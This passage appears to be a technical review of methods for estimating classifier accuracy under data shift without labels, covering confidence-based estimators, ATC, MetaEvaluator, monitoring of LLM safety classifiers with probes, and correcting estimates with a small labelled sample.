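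Average confidence can also estimate these measures if it is calculated separately for flagged and unflagged patients. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 of 5,000 patients with an average confidence of 80%, and clears the other 4,000 with an average confidence of 95%. If these confidences are accurate, there are 800 true positives, 200 false positives, 3,800 true negatives and 200 false negatives. Accuracy is then 92%, and both recall and PPV are 80%.

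If only 600 of the flagged patients are ill, accuracy is 88% and PPV is 60%. The accuracy estimate is off by 4 points, but the PPV estimate is off by 20. Even severe overconfidence about the flagged patients has little effect on overall accuracy because the group is small.

The results were similar. Estimates from average confidence were considerably worse for recall than for accuracy, and failed badly for PPV and for the F1-score, which combines the two. Flühmann and colleagues gave ATC two thresholds, one for flagged patients and one for the rest, and matched each to the share of correct predictions in that group of the validation set. This version of ATC performed best overall. Temperature scaling gave no clear improvement in their preliminary tests.

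They also created two artificial shifts. For the first, they added white bars to the sides of some X-rays, so that the bars matched the diagnosis in 80% of the training images. They then varied this share from 0% to 100% in the test images. The classifier learned to use the bars, as the one in the earlier example used the emergency-ward stamp. When accuracy fell, the estimates also fell, but by less. ATC was again among the best methods, but its estimates were not exact here, although they had been exact in the earlier example, where only the share of matching stamps changed.

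The second shift changed the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 38% to between 5% and 95%. No method worked well overall. Recall does not depend on how common a disease is, so the simpler versions of ATC and the difference of confidences, which adjusted less to the new mix of patients, estimated it well. Accuracy and PPV do depend on it, and the methods that treated the two groups separately followed the direction of their change but still had large errors. A method designed for label shift might do better if the hospital knew that only the share of ill patients had changed.

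### Monitoring when labels arrive late

In some uses, labels arrive long after the prediction. A bank may not learn whether a borrower defaults until years after its classifier approved the loan. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, studied using average confidence to estimate accuracy during this wait. They found that it often beat more complicated estimators, but that the best choice depended heavily on the case.

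This differs from the 2022 results, in which ATC had a lower error than average confidence on every dataset. Calibration may explain the difference. Average confidence needs no correction if the classifier is well calibrated on the new data, but Garg and colleagues mostly tested image networks that were badly overconfident on shifted images. A developer monitoring a loan classifier can wait for the first delayed labels and check which estimator has been most accurate so far, though a later shift may be of a different kind.

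Companies often monitor changes in the inputs instead of estimating accuracy. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that this is a poor substitute. A bank can't tell from a change in inputs how much accuracy its classifier has lost, if any. If the bank started lending to more people with very secure jobs, its inputs would change, but its classifier might become more accurate. Their method estimates the performance of binary classifiers on tabular data, assuming covariate shift.

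### Language and vision-language models

Many companies use language models as classifiers, for example to block unsafe chatbot answers. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimated how often such safety classifiers are wrong. They trained a small linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from a safety classifier's internal state whether its verdict agrees with a company's written policy. The average predicted probability of agreement estimates the safety classifier's accuracy, measured against the policy.

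The probes need labelled examples of the policy, and another language model, acting as a judge, provided the labels. On new examples from the same datasets, the probes' expected calibration error was between 0.011 and 0.014, so their average confidence was within about 1.4 percentage points of the rate at which they agreed with the judge.

Sandoval and Topcu used separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, similar to the two thresholds for chest X-rays. A wrong "safe" verdict lets harmful text through, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks harmless text. In all 60 comparisons, the corrected verdicts were more accurate with separate probes than with a shared probe.

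To simulate a shift, they gradually added a category of harmful requests that the probes had not seen in training. They did this ten times for each of ten categories. An unlabelled monitor, which counted low probabilities of agreement, raised an alarm in all 100 runs, by which point the new category made up a median of 11.5% of the traffic. This tests whether the monitor can detect a problem, which is easier than estimating accuracy after the shift. After an alarm, the company still has to label fresh examples to recalibrate the probes. With a limited number of labels, recalibration restored performance in 79 of the 100 runs. The monitor can also miss a fall in accuracy that doesn't change how often low probabilities occur.

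Confidence is less reliable for language models that reason through harder questions. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) tested methods for predicting whether answers from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, were correct. The methods' average expected calibration errors ranged from 0.18 to 0.25, so average confidence could differ from accuracy by about 20 percentage points, although errors in opposite directions may partly cancel. The methods gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only about 62% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

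Some recent work on vision-language models focuses on finding individual mistakes. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for CLIP on newly collected, corrupted and unusually difficult ImageNet images. A person can use such a method to choose which images to check first, but ranking images by risk doesn't show how many predictions are wrong.

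### Learning from other models

Deng and Zheng's approach requires a new accuracy predictor for every classifier. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Learning to Evaluate* with MetaEvaluator, a small neural network that learns from many reference models how shifts in the data affect accuracy.

1. They created labelled datasets with many kinds of shift. For images, they used a generative model to change the lighting, materials, camera angle, background or weather while keeping the class the same.
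2. They ran each reference model on samples of these datasets and recorded its true accuracy. They also computed three distances between the model's feature vectors on the shifted data and on its training data.
3. MetaEvaluator learned to predict accuracy from the three distances and a list of 512 numbers specific to each model. These numbers let it learn that one model loses more accuracy than another for the same distance.
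4. For a new model, they kept MetaEvaluator fixed and adjusted only the 512 numbers, using the model's accuracy on some of the labelled synthetic data. They could then estimate its accuracy on an unlabelled target dataset.

The method needs labelled synthetic data for the same kind of task, but no labels from the target data. Creating the synthetic data and training MetaEvaluator took about three hours, and evaluating each new model then took one or two minutes.

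Pham and colleagues tested it on image classification and on translating questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. Each SQL answer is either right or wrong, although the task isn't classification. The table shows average errors in percentage points over five new models per task.

| Method | Image classification | Questions to SQL |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 17.5 | 17.7 |
| Difference of confidences | 16.6 | 15.9 |
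| Deng and Zheng's method | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| Average accuracy on the most similar labelled datasets | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| MetaEvaluator | 3.8 | 3.7 |

They also tested models that provide only text output, using a separate language model to turn that text into feature vectors. The error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.1, 4.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for Gemini 3 Pro. The best competing method had an average error of 10.9 points over the five models in this test.

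MetaEvaluator's advantage depends on its reference models and synthetic shifts. Its error was 3.1 points when the reference models covered at least three quarters of the network designs in the test, and 7.5 points when they covered less than a quarter. Reducing the variety of the synthetic data to a quarter or less raised the error to 6.8 points. A shift unlike any of the synthetic ones could presumably raise the error further, as with Deng and Zheng's altered copies.

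There are two reasons to be cautious about the results for the competing methods. ATC's error of 17.5 points is far above the 2 to 4 points that Garg and colleagues measured on most kinds of shift, though the target datasets differ. For one other method, the results table gives an average of 11.3 points, but the five values in its row average 10.1. Independent tests on real shifts would better show how much MetaEvaluator improves on simpler methods.

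### Correcting the estimate with a few labels

A hospital that can label 200 random X-rays from its folder doesn't have to choose between those labels and the classifier's confidence. Suppose the average confidence on the whole folder is 86%. On the 200 labelled images, the average confidence is 87% but the accuracy is only 80%, so the classifier is overconfident by 7 points. Subtracting this from the average confidence on the folder gives

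$$\hat{a} = \bar{c}_t + (a_n - \bar{c}_n) = 86 + (80 - 87) = 79\%,$$

where $\bar{c}_t$ is the average confidence on the folder, and $a_n$ and $\bar{c}_n$ are the accuracy and average confidence on the $n$ labelled images.

This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The formula is the same as for the difference of confidences, but the labelled images come from the new hospital instead of the source data, so there is no need to assume that overconfidence stays the same after a shift. If the labelled images are a random sample of the folder, the corrected estimate is right on average, however badly calibrated the classifier is.

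The estimate is one point below the accuracy on the labelled images because those images seem slightly easier than the rest, with an average confidence of 87% instead of 86%. Whether this adjustment helps depends on how closely confidence tracks correctness. Let $R$ be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let $C$ be its confidence. If the folder is very large, the two standard errors are

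$$\text{labels alone: } \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{n}} \qquad \text{corrected: } \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(R - C)}{n}}.$$

The corrected estimate has the smaller standard error if

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(R, C)}{\text{Var}(C)} > \frac{1}{2}.$$

The left-hand side is the slope of a straight line that predicts correctness from confidence. The correction therefore beats using the labels alone if accuracy rises on average by more than half a point for each extra point of confidence. The slope is 1 for a calibrated classifier and for one that is overconfident by 7 points at every confidence level.

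Suppose accuracy is 80% and confidence has a standard deviation of 20 points. The table shows the standard error with 200 labels and how many random labels would give the same precision without the correction.

| Estimate | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 2.8 | 200 |
| Corrected, slope 1 | 2.4 | 267 |
| Corrected, slope 0.25 | 3.0 | 178 |

With a slope of 1, the correction improves the estimate as much as 67 extra labels would. With a slope of 0.25, it makes the estimate slightly worse, because differences in confidence between the labelled images and the folder mostly don't reflect differences in accuracy. A severe shift could lower the slope this much, since the classifier may be as confident about its mistakes as its correct predictions.

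The hospital can avoid most of this risk by adjusting for only part of the difference in confidence:

$$\hat{a} = a_n + \lambda\,(\bar{c}_t - \bar{c}_n)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the corrected estimate of 79%, and setting it to 0 gives the labels-only estimate of 80%. The best $\lambda$ is the slope, which the hospital can estimate from its 200 labelled images. If the slope is 0.25, the estimate is 79.75%, and its standard error is almost the same as that of the labels-only estimate.

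In these examples, most of the precision comes from the labels. At 80% accuracy, an estimate from 200 random labels alone is off by about 2.3 points on average, less than half the 5-point error of the label-free estimates for X-rays from other collections. The method of Shanmugam and colleagues can extract more information from the unlabelled images, but it relies on a statistical model, while the simple correction needs only a random sample.
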